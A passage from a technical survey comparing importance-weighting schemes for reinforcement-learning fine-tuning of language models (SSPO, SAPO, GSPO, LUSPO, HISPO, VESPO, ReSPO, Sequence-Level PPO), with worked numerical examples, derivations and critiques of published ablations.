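
$$w(\rho) = \frac{1}{1 + (\log\rho/\tau)^2}$$

A token's weight is $w(\rho)$ times the geometric mean of all the gates in the response. The first factor reduces the weight of individual tokens whose ratio is far from 1, and the second is the same for every token in the response. With $\tau = 0.2$, $w$ falls to one half at a ratio of 1.22 or 0.82. Because the arctangent is bounded, the second factor stays between 0.73 and 1.37 at this $\tau$, however far the policy has moved.

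Glazyrina and colleagues required the gate to be smooth, never decrease, and have a value and slope of 1 at $\rho = 1$, so that fresh samples give the usual gradient. The token weight also had to peak at $\rho = 1$ and vanish for very large ratios. They tried five gates that meet these requirements, built from sigmoids, arctangents and a double exponential. They found that the arctangent gates did best and suggest that this is because the geometric mean already dampens outliers, so the gate can safely let moderately stale tokens contribute.

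### One response under five rules

Suppose a response with positive advantage has four tokens, with ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 2. The table shows the weight each method gives each token's gradient before dividing by length, which all the methods do.

| Method | First three tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Token ratios with no limit | 1 | 2 |
| GRPO, upper limit 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| GSPO, upper limit 1.0004 | 0 | 0 |
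| GMPO, upper limit $e^{0.4}$ | 1.11 | 0 |
| SAPO, $\tau = 1$ | 1 | 1.57 |
| SSPO, $\tau = 0.2$ | 1.07 | 0.08 |

GSPO computes $s = 2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$ and drops the whole response. It does the same to any response of up to about 1,700 tokens if one token doubles in probability and all the other ratios are 1.

GMPO clips the last ratio to 1.49, which makes the geometric mean $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$. The clipped token gets no gradient, but it slightly raises the weight of the other tokens.

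SAPO shrinks the last token's weight from 2 to 1.57, which is still more than the weight of 1 given to a token whose probability hasn't changed. At this temperature, the weight peaks at a ratio of about 2 and drops below 1 only beyond about 3.5. The gate therefore protects against extreme ratios but hardly restrains a token whose probability has doubled, which GRPO would have stopped at a ratio of 1.2. SSPO's gate is much narrower and almost removes the token. With $\tau = 0.5$, the other setting that Glazyrina and colleagues tried for positive advantages, the last token's weight is 0.39.

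### Temperature matters more than shape

Denisov, Glazyrina and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Gate Functions in Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, kept SAPO's objective and changed only the gate. They compared the sigmoid with three alternatives that differ in how fast the slope $f'(\rho)$ falls away from 1:

| Gate | Slope $f'(\rho)$ | Decay |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (SAPO) | $\mathrm{sech}^2(\tau(\rho-1)/2)$ | exponential |
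| Error function | $e^{-\tau^2(\rho-1)^2/2}$ | Gaussian |
| Softsign | $(1+\tau^2(\rho-1)^2)^{-3/2}$ | cubic |
| Arctangent | $(1+\tau^2(\rho-1)^2)^{-1}$ | quadratic |

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on mathematics problems for 5,000 steps with two updates per batch. No gate led on all three benchmarks, and temperature had a clearer effect than the choice of gate. With the error-function gate, training collapsed at a temperature of about 1 and worked best at 10 for positive advantages and 12 for negative ones. It did worse at 13 and 15, where the gate suppressed too many tokens. The other gates, including the sigmoid, behaved similarly.

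Gao and colleagues successfully trained a 30-billion-parameter model with their default sigmoid temperature of about 1, so the right temperature seems to depend on the set-up. At a temperature of 10, the slope of the sigmoid gate halves when the ratio is 0.18 away from 1, close to where GRPO clips. The best soft gate in this study was therefore a smoothed version of the usual hard limit, and SAPO's looser default is not an advantage in itself.

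Denisov and colleagues also propose the effective update ratio, which measures how much a gate lets through by averaging its slope over all tokens in a step. For GRPO it equals the share of tokens that are not clipped. It fell as the temperature rose. It also fell when the policy's entropy rose, because a more varied policy produces more tokens with unusual ratios.

A higher temperature $\tau$ makes SAPO's gate narrower but SSPO's wider, and this difference seems to have caused a mistake. Glazyrina and colleagues say that they want the gradients of negative-advantage tokens to decay faster, and like Gao and colleagues they give those tokens the higher temperature (0.3 compared with 0.2, or 0.6 compared with 0.5). In SSPO this makes the gradients decay more slowly. A token whose probability has halved keeps 16% of its weight at $\tau = 0.3$ and 8% at 0.2. For the SAPO runs in their comparison,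 Glazyrina and colleagues list lower temperatures for negative advantages than for positive ones, an order that Gao and colleagues found unstable. Unless the list has the two values swapped, this put SAPO at a disadvantage.

### Two biases from dividing by length

Taking the $T$-th root makes the weight stable but removes most of the correction. In the two-response example from the first section, the exact weights of 1.6 and 0.4 gave the correct average reward of 0.8. If the responses have four tokens each, the length-normalised weight of the rewarded one is $1.6^{1/4} \approx 1.12$, and the estimate is 0.56. At 1,000 tokens the estimate is 0.5002, almost the same as the uncorrected 0.5.

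The root also introduces a length bias into the gradient. Differentiating $W^{1/T}$ brings down a factor of $1/T$, which favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. GRPO has the same bias because it averages over tokens.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that length bias does more harm in GSPO. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model under identical settings, responses grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO. They attribute the difference to clipping. In GRPO, good and bad responses contribute about equally, so the preferences for short correct answers and long incorrect ones roughly cancel. GSPO clips far more responses, and more bad ones than good ones, so the preference for short correct answers outweighs the other. The imbalance arises partly because developers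 usually set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one. The calculation above, in which 44% of bad responses and 17% of good ones were clipped, supports this explanation, though part of that imbalance would remain even with equal limits.

The training data also affect response length. With GSPO, responses became drastically shorter when the model trained on a broad set of visual questions, but adding a set of harder mathematics problems made them longer. If only long reasoning earns the reward, this incentive can outweigh the bias in the loss.

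Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by its length. The factor $1/T_i$ cancels, and the gradient for one response becomes

$$\frac{s_i A_i}{G}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

On fresh samples this is plain REINFORCE, so it removes the length bias completely. The bias from the $T$-th root remains, because the weight is still $s_i$ instead of the exact gradient's $W_i$.

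### Are the weights needed at all?

If GSPO's weights are always close to 1, removing them should change little. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems, updating the copy that generated responses only once every eight training updates. One version used GSPO's weights and clipping (with limits of 0.0006 and 0.0008), and the other kept the clipping but set every weight to 1. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. Yao and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, but any other result is hard to imagine. A weight that differs from 1 by a fraction of a percent has almost no effect on training, so GSPO is in effect REINFORCE with a rule for discarding responses.

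The same was true of token-level weights, where the result is less predictable. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, GRPO and a version with clipping but no weights performed almost identically, while REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. When the range of allowed ratios was widened from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0, the version without weights learned faster and remained stable, except when all the training data came from the initial model. Raising GRPO's learning rate did not close the gap.

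This seems to conflict with the MiniRL experiments in the previous section, where training collapsed rapidly without the correction for mismatch. Those runs used a much larger model, long responses and a deliberately large mismatch. In that setting, token ratios contain information about which probabilities are unreliable. Together, the results suggest that token weights matter when the mismatch is large, but can be dropped when staleness is the only problem and clipping keeps it small.

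Yao and colleagues also offer a theory of why REINFORCE can work without weights. It has three steps. They first imagine that each update tries to solve a small problem of its own, which is to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty towards the policy as it stands now, $\pi_{\text{now}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{now}})$$

The solution is the tilted target with $\pi_{\text{now}}$ in place of the fixed reference. So at the optimum, the penalised rewards $a_i = r_i - \lambda \log(\pi(y_i|x)/\pi_{\text{now}}(y_i|x))$ are equal for all responses to a prompt.

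The second step turns this into a loss, the sum of $(a_i - a_j)^2$ over all pairs in a group of $K$ responses. It is the variance loss of Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony, except that the reference moves with the policy.

The last step is to take only one gradient step, starting from $\pi_{\text{now}}$. All the log-ratios are zero at that point, so each $a_i$ is just $r_i$, and the step is proportional to

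$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward. This is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline, and the derivation never assumed that the responses came from the current policy.

The derivation shows that the update makes sense for stale data, but not that repeating it leads to the best policy, and Yao and colleagues give a counterexample. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the behaviour policy picks them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.58. If the policy has one score per action, the update changes the three scores in proportion to $0.3 \times (-0.58) = -0.174$, $0.6 \times 0.22 = 0.132$ and $0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042$. These changes do not depend on the current policy, so while the data stay the same, the second action's score rises fastest and the policy converges to that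 action, although the third has a higher reward. Exact importance weights would prevent this. Without them, training has to limit how far the policy moves on any one set of data, or favour the better samples in it.

On this view, clipping is one of several ways to limit how far the policy moves, and soft alternatives can act on the whole response. Yao and colleagues reinterpret two existing algorithms as such alternatives. One, from the developers of the Kimi models, adds a penalty proportional to $(\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y|x))^2$ to REINFORCE. The other, Meta's Asymmetric REINFORCE, lowers the baseline by a constant $b$, which adds $b \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ to the objective for every sampled response. On average, this is a penalty of $b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, up to a constant. Unlike clipping, both penalties pull the policy back towards the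 model that generated the data.

### Segments

A reasoning trace of thousands of tokens may contain a set-up, a derivation, a correction and a final answer. A single sequence-level weight applies equally to all of these parts, while token-level weights react to every small fluctuation. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) instead applies the weight and the clipping to segments longer than a token but shorter than the full response. It divides the response where the model was most uncertain about the next token. To find these points, it computes the entropy of each next-token distribution during generation, smooths it, and places boundaries at local peaks above the response's 60th percentile, with neighbouring boundaries more than 64 tokens apart.

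Each segment then has its own ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and PPO's clipping rule keeps or drops the whole segment. Suppose a boundary splits the four-token response above in half. The halves have ratios of 1 and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so with an upper limit of 1.2, training keeps the first half and drops the second. GSPO would drop both halves, and GRPO would drop only the last token.

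HISPO also divides the advantage among the segments. Segment $k$ gets a share proportional to $e^{\bar{H}_k}$, where $\bar{H}_k$ is its average entropy, and HISPO divides that share equally among the segment's tokens. If two segments have average entropies of 0.8 and 0.3, their shares are 62% and 38%. Because the share does not depend on the segment's length, there is a length bias within the response. With equal entropies, each token in a 100-token segment gets ten times the gradient of each token in a 1,000-token segment.

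Lai-Dang and Shin tested HISPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training only a small set of added weights. In a fresh evaluation on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem, the HISPO-trained model solved 1.3 percentage points more problems than the GSPO-trained one, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 4.2. They did not compare their boundaries with random ones or their entropy-based shares with equal ones, so even a clear gain would not show that placing boundaries at uncertain tokens helps.

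Dynamic Hybrid Policy Optimization mixes the token ratio and the sequence ratio. Segment Policy Optimization leaves the ratios unchanged and estimates a separate advantage for each segment by sampling. This addresses a different problem, which is that HISPO gives every segment the sign of the whole response's advantage and so still reinforces a mistaken step in a correct solution.

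## Can the weighting be derived instead of chosen by hand?

GSPO, GMPO, SAPO and SSPO each use a weight whose shape was chosen by hand because it seemed sensible. In *VESPO*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, instead specified what a good weight should achieve and derived a formula from that. Their method, variational sequence-level soft policy optimisation (VESPO), applies the formula to the full sequence weight $W$, without taking the $T$-th root. The derivation fixes the form of the weight but not its two constants, and the values they use partly defeat the derivation's original aims.

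### Every weight implies a sampling distribution

Suppose that a method multiplies each response's gradient by some function $\phi$ of its sequence weight, so that the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\phi(W)\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Multiplying the behaviour policy's probabilities by $\phi(W)$ and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a new distribution:

$$Q(y|x) = \frac{\mu(y|x)\,\phi(W)}{Z_\phi}, \qquad Z_\phi = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi(W)]$$

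A weighted average over samples from $\mu$ equals $Z_\phi$ times a plain average over samples from $Q$. Choosing a weight therefore means choosing the distribution that the responses are treated as coming from. With $\phi = 1$, $Q$ is $\mu$, and with $\phi = W$, it is the current policy. In the earlier two-response example, $\mu$ was (0.5, 0.5), the policy was (0.8, 0.2) and the exact weights were 1.6 and 0.4. Taking the square root of these weights gives $Q$ = (0.67, 0.33), which lies between $\mu$ and the policy.

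GSPO's length-normalised weight corresponds to $Q \propto \mu^{1-1/T}\,\pi_\theta^{1/T}$. For a 1,000-token response, the exponents are 0.999 and 0.001, so $Q$ is almost identical to $\mu$. GRPO gives the tokens of one response different weights, so it has no such $Q$, which Shen and colleagues consider a flaw.

Unequal token weights can be justified, however. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weight each token by the product of the ratios up to and including its own. They prove that this gives the exact gradient on average, and that the weight varies less than $W$ because it leaves out the ratios of later tokens. When the two policies are close, the weight of the 100th token in a 1,000-token response has about a tenth of the variance of $W$. But the proof requires an advantage that depends only on the text so far. Their algorithm,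 like GRPO, uses the reward for the finished response, which also depends on later tokens, so some bias remains in practice.

### The problem that VESPO solves

Shen and colleagues want $Q$ to stay close to $\mu$, which supplies the samples, and also to approach the policy, which is the distribution that the exact gradient requires. They minimise a mixture of two divergences under a constraint:

$$\min_Q\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\mu) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[W] \leq C$$

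The constraint is meant to control variance. If $\phi(W)$ is close to $W$, the mean of $W$ under $Q$ is close to $\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]$, which becomes very large for long responses.

Since $\log \pi_\theta = \log \mu + \log W$, the mixture simplifies to $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\mu) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log W]$. Minimising it is the KL-penalised problem from the second section in another setting, with $\mu$ as the prior, $\log W$ as the reward and $1/\alpha$ as $\beta$. The constraint brings in a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$, which subtracts $\lambda W$ from the reward. The task is then to maximise

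$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\alpha \log W - \lambda W] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\mu)$$

The solution is again the prior times the exponential of the reward:

$$Q^* \propto \mu\,e^{\alpha \log W - \lambda W} = \mu\,W^\alpha e^{-\lambda W}, \qquad \phi(W) = W^\alpha e^{-\lambda W}$$

The power $W^\alpha$ reduces the weight of responses that the policy has moved away from, and the exponential reduces the weight of responses whose probability has grown a lot. With $\alpha = 1$ and no constraint, the formula is the exact weight $W$.

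### The weights in use

Fresh samples should have a weight of 1, so Shen and colleagues rescale the formula to

$$\phi(W) = W^{c_1}\,e^{c_2(1-W)}$$

They set $(c_1, c_2)$ to (2, 3) for responses with positive advantage and (3, 2) for those with negative advantage. The two settings give these weights:

| Sequence weight $W$ | Positive advantage (2, 3) | Negative advantage (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.245 | 0.014 |
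| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 7.4 | 0.0000003 | 0.001 |

The weight peaks at $W = c_1/c_2$. For good responses, the peak is 1.21 at $W = 0.67$, and for bad ones it is 1.24 at $W = 1.5$. VESPO therefore gives the most weight to good responses that have become a little less likely since sampling and bad ones that have become a little more likely. PPO doesn't clip either group, however far the ratio has moved, whereas VESPO shrinks the weight towards zero for any response whose probability has changed a great deal in either direction.

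The software sums the token log-ratios to get $\log W$, computes $\phi$, and treats $\phi$ as a constant when differentiating. On average this gives the same update as maximising $A\,f(W)$, where $f$ is a smooth curve with slope $\phi(W)/W$. The curve levels off as $W$ grows, much as PPO's objective goes flat beyond the clipping limit, but without a corner at the limit.

Hugging Face's training library TRL lists VESPO among its *grpo trainer* loss types. In *feat(grpo_trainer.py): Variational Sequence-Level Soft Policy Optimization (VESPO)*, casinca (2026) proposed the code, copying the original implementation's restriction of $\log W$ to between about −18.4 and 20, and wondered whether the exact lower limit mattered. It can hardly matter, since the weight is practically zero at both ends. The TRL version also accepts only those corrections for training–inference mismatch that cap or mask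 the ratios of single tokens, so a token-level limit still applies alongside the sequence-level weight.

### A bound on the variance

The noise in a weighted average depends on $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi(W)^2]$. To connect this to the constraint, let $K$ be the largest value that $\phi(W)/W$ can take. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi(W)^2] = Z_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi(W)] \;\leq\; Z_\phi K\,\mathbb{E}_Q[W] \;\leq\; Z_\phi K C$$

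The first step is the change of distribution, the second replaces $\phi(W)$ with the larger $KW$, and the third applies the constraint.

The bound is useful only if $K$ is finite. For VESPO's formula, $\phi(W)/W = W^{c_1-1}e^{c_2(1-W)}$. If $c_1$ is below 1, this ratio grows without limit as $W$ approaches zero, and the inequality no longer constrains anything. If $c_1$ is at least 1, the ratio has a maximum, which is 2.46 for the positive setting and exactly 1 for the negative one. Shen and colleagues therefore treat $c_1 \geq 1$ as the principled range.

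This particular proof needs the requirement on $c_1$, but a smaller $c_1$ would not make the variance infinite. With $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 2$, the weight never exceeds 2.24, so its mean square cannot exceed 5.1 on any data. With the deployed constants, the same argument gives a limit of about 1.5, which does not depend on $C$.

### What the ablations test

Shen and colleagues varied two parts of the design on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters.

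The first ablation restored length normalisation by replacing $W$ with $W^{1/T}$ or $W^{1/\sqrt{T}}$. With $W^{1/T}$, the KL divergence rose sharply around step 350, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed. With $W^{1/\sqrt{T}}$, the reward levelled off at about 0.58 and then slowly declined. Without normalisation, training stayed stable and reached the highest reward. Shen and colleagues attribute the problems with normalisation to a feedback loop in which long responses escape down-weighting and dominate each update, so the model writes even longer ones.

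The comparison is somewhat unfair because the variants seem to have kept the constants chosen for the full $W$. If a 5,000-token response has $\log W = -5$, the $T$-th root of $W$ is 0.999, and $\phi$ is within 0.1% of 1 for either sign of the advantage. The normalised variant was therefore close to REINFORCE with no weights and no limit on staleness, which Yao and colleagues had already seen collapse. GSPO avoids this problem by clipping at 1.0004. The result shows that training needs some limit and that normalisation removes VESPO's limit unless someone rescales the constants, but not that normalised weights are harmful with a suitable limit.

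The second ablation used the same constants for good and bad responses. With (3, 2), learning was slower and ended at a slightly lower reward. With (2, 3), training became unstable and the reward dropped. Shen and colleagues conclude that the constants can vary moderately as long as they sufficiently reduce the weight of bad responses with $W$ below 1. At $W = 0.135$, switching from (3, 2) to (2, 3) raises the weight of a bad response from 0.014 to 0.245, so training keeps lowering the probability of text that the policy is already unlikely to produce.

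The same change has a second effect, though. A bad response that has doubled in probability drops from a weight of 1.08 to 0.20, so training loses much of its power to correct a growing mistake. Either effect could cause the instability. (The discussion of this ablation also credits the design with a stronger exponential term for bad responses, when the constants give them the weaker one.)

### Training–inference mismatch

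VESPO defines $\mu$ as whatever produced the samples, so a single weight can cover both staleness and the discrepancy between generating and training software. Shen and colleagues tested this on the same mixture-of-experts model. Plain GRPO levelled off at a training reward of about 0.60, and either of two engineering fixes, truncated importance sampling or the routing replay method R2, improved it. VESPO without any fix was about as stable as GRPO with R2, and VESPO with R2 did best. The team confirmed in a reply to a reader on the paper's Hugging Face page that replay was off in every run not labelled otherwise.

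These results support using VESPO alongside replay, but they are a weaker test of mismatch than one would expect from the label, because R2 removes only the routing changes caused by staleness. R3 would have been a better comparison.

The size of the mismatch is also puzzling. If the divergence of 0.0015 that Ma and colleagues measured on a model of this type is an average per token, then $\log W$ averages about −7.5 for a 5,000-token response before any update. At that value, VESPO would give a good response a weight of 0.000006. VESPO plainly learned from more than a tiny fraction of its data, so either the mismatch must have been much smaller in these runs, or the code must have computed $W$ in a way that left out most of the mismatch.

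### How much is derived?

The derivation contains two free parameters, $\alpha$ and $C$, and the experiments set neither as the theory describes. Shen and colleagues call $c_1$ and $c_2$ tunable hyperparameters. In an appendix on limitations, they say that users must choose the values and suggest scheduling or learning them in future work.

In theory, $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the mean of $W$ under $Q$ equal to $C$, so it would change as the policy changed. VESPO instead fixes $c_2$, the deployed version of $\lambda$, and this choice implies a value of $C$. In the two-response example, the constants for good responses give weights of 0.42 and 0.97, so $Q$ = (0.30, 0.70) and the mean of $W$ under $Q$, which is the implied $C$, is 0.77. The mean of $W$ under $\mu$ is always exactly 1, so even the original samples would violate this constraint.

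This $Q$ also lies on the wrong side of $\mu$. The policy is at (0.8, 0.2) and the samples came from (0.5, 0.5), but the weights make them look as if they came from a distribution even further from the policy. The cause is the slope of $\phi$ at $W = 1$, which is $c_1 - c_2$ and would be 1 for the exact weight. VESPO's slope is also 1 for bad responses, so it corrects small changes properly. For good responses its slope is −1, so the correction has the right size but the wrong direction.

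Giving less weight to good responses that have already become more likely is not necessarily bad for training. It is a way to keep the policy from concentrating on a few of them, and clipping does this too. But it limits how far the policy moves, while the purpose of the derivation was to find a better estimate of the gradient.

A related problem is that the variance bound requires values of $c_1$ for which $Q$ is no longer a compromise between $\mu$ and the policy. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, both divergences have positive coefficients and, without the constraint, $Q$ lies between the two distributions. When $\alpha = 2$, the coefficients are −1 and 2, so the objective rewards distance from $\mu$. There is still a unique solution, but without the exponential it is proportional to $\pi_\theta^2/\mu$, which overshoots the policy and gives (0.94, 0.06) in the example. Shen and colleagues'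 appendix describes $c_1$ as an inverse temperature, which is consistent with the formula but no longer fits the original picture of a compromise.

A more general difficulty is that any positive weight can be derived this way. With $\mu$ as the prior, $\log \phi(W)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$, the tilted target is $\mu\,\phi(W)$. For instance, GSPO's weight before clipping is optimal for the reward $\frac{1}{T}\log W$. A derivation therefore supports a weight only to the extent that its objective and constraints are independently justified. Here the justification explains why the formula has one factor for small $W$ and another for large $W$, but it does not explain the numerical values, or why good and bad responses need different ones, since the response's reward does not appear in the problem.

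In VESPO's favour, Shen and colleagues used the same four constants for both mathematics and code without retuning. The formula may give a convenient family of weightings to search, and it doesn't seem to need a new search for every task.

### Long responses lose weight

Because VESPO leaves out the root, it inherits the spread of $W$, which grows with length. The earlier model of independent token log-ratios with a standard deviation of 0.02 shows how much this could matter. The table gives the share of responses whose weight would fall below 0.1:

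| Tokens per response | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 89% | 94% |

This is still far better than using $W$ itself, which cut the effective sample size to 2% of the batch size at 10,000 tokens. But much of the compute used to generate the batch would be wasted.

Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, measured the spread by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with VESPO, making 32 updates per batch, and recording $W$ for about 16,000 good responses averaging 880 tokens. Only 43% had a $W$ between 0.61 and 1.65. 26% were above that range, where VESPO's weight is below 0.39, and half of these were above 2.7, where it is below 0.05. About 4% were below 0.14, where the weight is at most 0.245. At this length, then, most of the lost weight belonged to good responses that the policy had already made more likely.

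The same measurements cast doubt on Shen and colleagues' claim that VESPO is free of length-dependent bias. The formula does not contain $T$, but long responses are more likely to have an extreme $W$. In Chen and colleagues' data, good responses with $W$ just below 1 averaged 759 tokens. Those with $W$ between 0.007 and 0.14 averaged 1,085, and those with $W$ between 7.4 and 148 averaged 1,259. VESPO shrinks the weights of the last two groups, so on average it learns less from longer responses.

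*Advantage Matching* (2026) reports another sign of a problem with whole-response weights, in a different algorithm. The average $W$ in its training batches deviated from 1, which the paper attributes to mismatch between the learned and sampling policies. Mismatch alone cannot shift the true average, which is 1 for any two policies if the recorded sampling probabilities are correct and the sampler can produce every response the policy can. Either the recorded probabilities were slightly wrong, or the batches were too small to include the rare, very large weights that bring the average up to 1.

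### A second derivation with a different answer

Chen and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, object mainly to how little weight VESPO gives good responses that have become unlikely. The weight is 0.245 at $W = 0.135$ and 0.006 at $W = 0.018$. These responses most need reinforcement because they are correct and the policy is losing them.

They began with the behaviour they wanted at the extremes. A good response should keep its weight as $W$ approaches zero, while the weight should vanish for good responses with a very large $W$ and for bad responses at both ends. To get there, they replaced the KL divergence in the mixture with a broader family of divergences. One member yields the ordinary average of 1 and $W$, and another yields $\sqrt{W}$. A second step multiplies the result by an exponential to control variance. Their method, ReSPO, uses

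$$\phi^{+}(W) = \frac{1+W}{2}\,e^{1-W}, \qquad \phi^{-}(W) = \sqrt{W}\,e^{2(1-\sqrt{W})}$$

for good and bad responses respectively. Chen and colleagues chose the constants by argument instead of by trying them out. They weighted $\mu$ and the policy equally, put the peak for good responses at exactly $W = 0$, and required both curves to have the same slope at $W = 1$. These conditions are reasonable but not compelling. Nothing in the theory says that the two slopes should match, for example, and at −0.5 both slopes have the opposite sign to the exact weight's.

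ReSPO gives unlikely good responses much more weight than VESPO does. In the second half of a 512-update test, 3.7% of VESPO's good responses had a $W$ between 0.007 and 0.14, and they received 1.1% of the total weight given to good responses. In the ReSPO run, 7.4% of good responses were in that range, and they received 14.8% of the weight. The average length of good responses also grew faster with ReSPO, by 43% compared with 10% for VESPO, which Chen and colleagues interpret as earlier learning from longer correct reasoning.

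ReSPO also complicates Shen and colleagues' conclusion from their second ablation. At $W = 0.135$, it gives bad responses a weight of 1.30, about five times the 0.245 in the unstable VESPO variant, yet ReSPO trained well. For bad responses that have doubled in probability, its weight is 0.62, compared with 0.20 in the VESPO variant. This fits the other explanation, that the variant failed because it stopped correcting mistakes that were becoming more common. The two teams used different batch sizes and response limits, so the comparison is only suggestive. Neither of ReSPO's weights meets the condition for VESPO's variance bound, because $\phi(W)/W$ is unbounded near zero for both.

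Chen and colleagues' comparison is also an independent test of VESPO with its published constants. With 32 updates per batch, they averaged the training score over the last 128 updates:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 18.4 | 49.3 |
| GRPO | 19.7 | 50.4 |
| VESPO | 23.0 | 52.3 |
| ReSPO (mean of three runs) | 27.1 | 57.9 |

VESPO therefore also outperformed the clipped methods when others tested it, though only ReSPO was run more than once. The standard deviation across ReSPO's three seeds was 0.5 points on the smaller model and just under 1 point on the larger one, much less than its lead over VESPO. With 16 updates per batch on the smaller model, however, VESPO finished 0.4 points ahead of ReSPO.

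## Which do better in experiments, sequence-level or token-level methods?

Neither sequence-level nor token-level methods consistently do better. On fresh samples every importance weight is 1, so any gap between methods must come from something other than the weights, such as the baseline. The weights matter on reused samples, but published rankings contradict each other, and teams testing their own method reported most of the large leads.

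### Human preferences and fresh samples

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is about the simplest sequence-level method. It adds the leave-one-out baseline to REINFORCE and subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. Ahmadian and colleagues reported in 2024 that it outperformed PPO on human-preference rewards, and they attributed this to PPO's critic. RLOO uses only real rewards, whereas PPO usually replaces part of the real reward with the critic's prediction, which reduces noise but biases the update when the prediction is wrong.

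A year later, Brown and colleagues kept both the critic and the token-level view. Their method, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), writes the value of choosing a token as

$$Q_\theta(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + V_\theta(x, y_{<t})$$

where $V_\theta$ is the critic's estimate for the text so far. Training fits $Q_\theta$ by squared error to a blend of the real outcome and the critic's later predictions. The policy appears inside $Q_\theta$, so fitting the values also updates the policy. (SPO, which uses the same identity without a critic, beat PPO over ten attempts per problem but not on a single attempt.)

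KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards, with about the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence, when tested on summaries of Reddit posts and single replies in a dialogue. The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model and settings that others had already tuned for PPO. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's outputs at every value of $\beta$ on both tasks, but each task had only 32 test prompts, so a 60% win rate would have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. The agreement across values of $\beta$ is weaker evidence than it seems, because every comparison used the same prompts.

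Brown and colleagues also varied how much KLQ relied on the critic's predictions, and early results suggested that relying on them helped. This may only appear to conflict with the explanation for RLOO's success, because KLQ sampled one response per prompt and so had no other responses to use as a baseline.

### A critic that reads only the prompt

Sequence-Level PPO (*SPPO*; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to predict, from the prompt alone, the policy's chance of solving a problem. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage, $A = r(x,y) - V(x)$, which is the reward minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.8, each token gets +0.2 when the answer is correct and −0.8 when it is wrong. The method needs one response per prompt, whereas GRPO needed eight in this comparison.

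They tested it on mathematics with two models that already reasoned at length. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Source of the baseline | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO | Critic that reads the text so far | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| RLOO | Other responses to the prompt | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| ReMax | The model's most likely response | 46.7 | 57.1 |
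| GRPO | Mean of eight responses | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| Sequence-Level PPO | Critic that reads only the prompt | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| The same, with a 1.5B critic | Critic that reads only the prompt | | 58.6 |

On the smaller model, Sequence-Level PPO beat GRPO by 1.0 point, and 0.8 of that came from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. The evidence on speed is stronger. On the 7B model, Sequence-Level PPO matched GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast, because it didn't have to generate groups of responses.

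It is less clear why PPO did worse. Wang and colleagues attribute it to bias in token-level credit, but noise from thousands of separate predictions per response is a more likely cause. They ran PPO with the setting that uses the full final reward, so its advantage is $r - V(x, y_{<t})$. A baseline that depends only on earlier text doesn't bias the gradient on fresh samples, however inaccurate it is. They also observed that PPO's critic could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only near the end, where the advantage of a correct answer shrinks. This shrinking is reasonable when the outcome is already settled.

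Giving PPO's critic the same loss as Sequence-Level PPO's did not fix the problem, so the difference in loss does not explain PPO's failure. The researchers stopped both PPO runs at 500 steps because performance was collapsing. Sequence-Level PPO keeps PPO's token ratios and token clipping, so this experiment supports a whole-response advantage but is not evidence for or against whole-response weights.

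### The Qwen team's tests on reused samples

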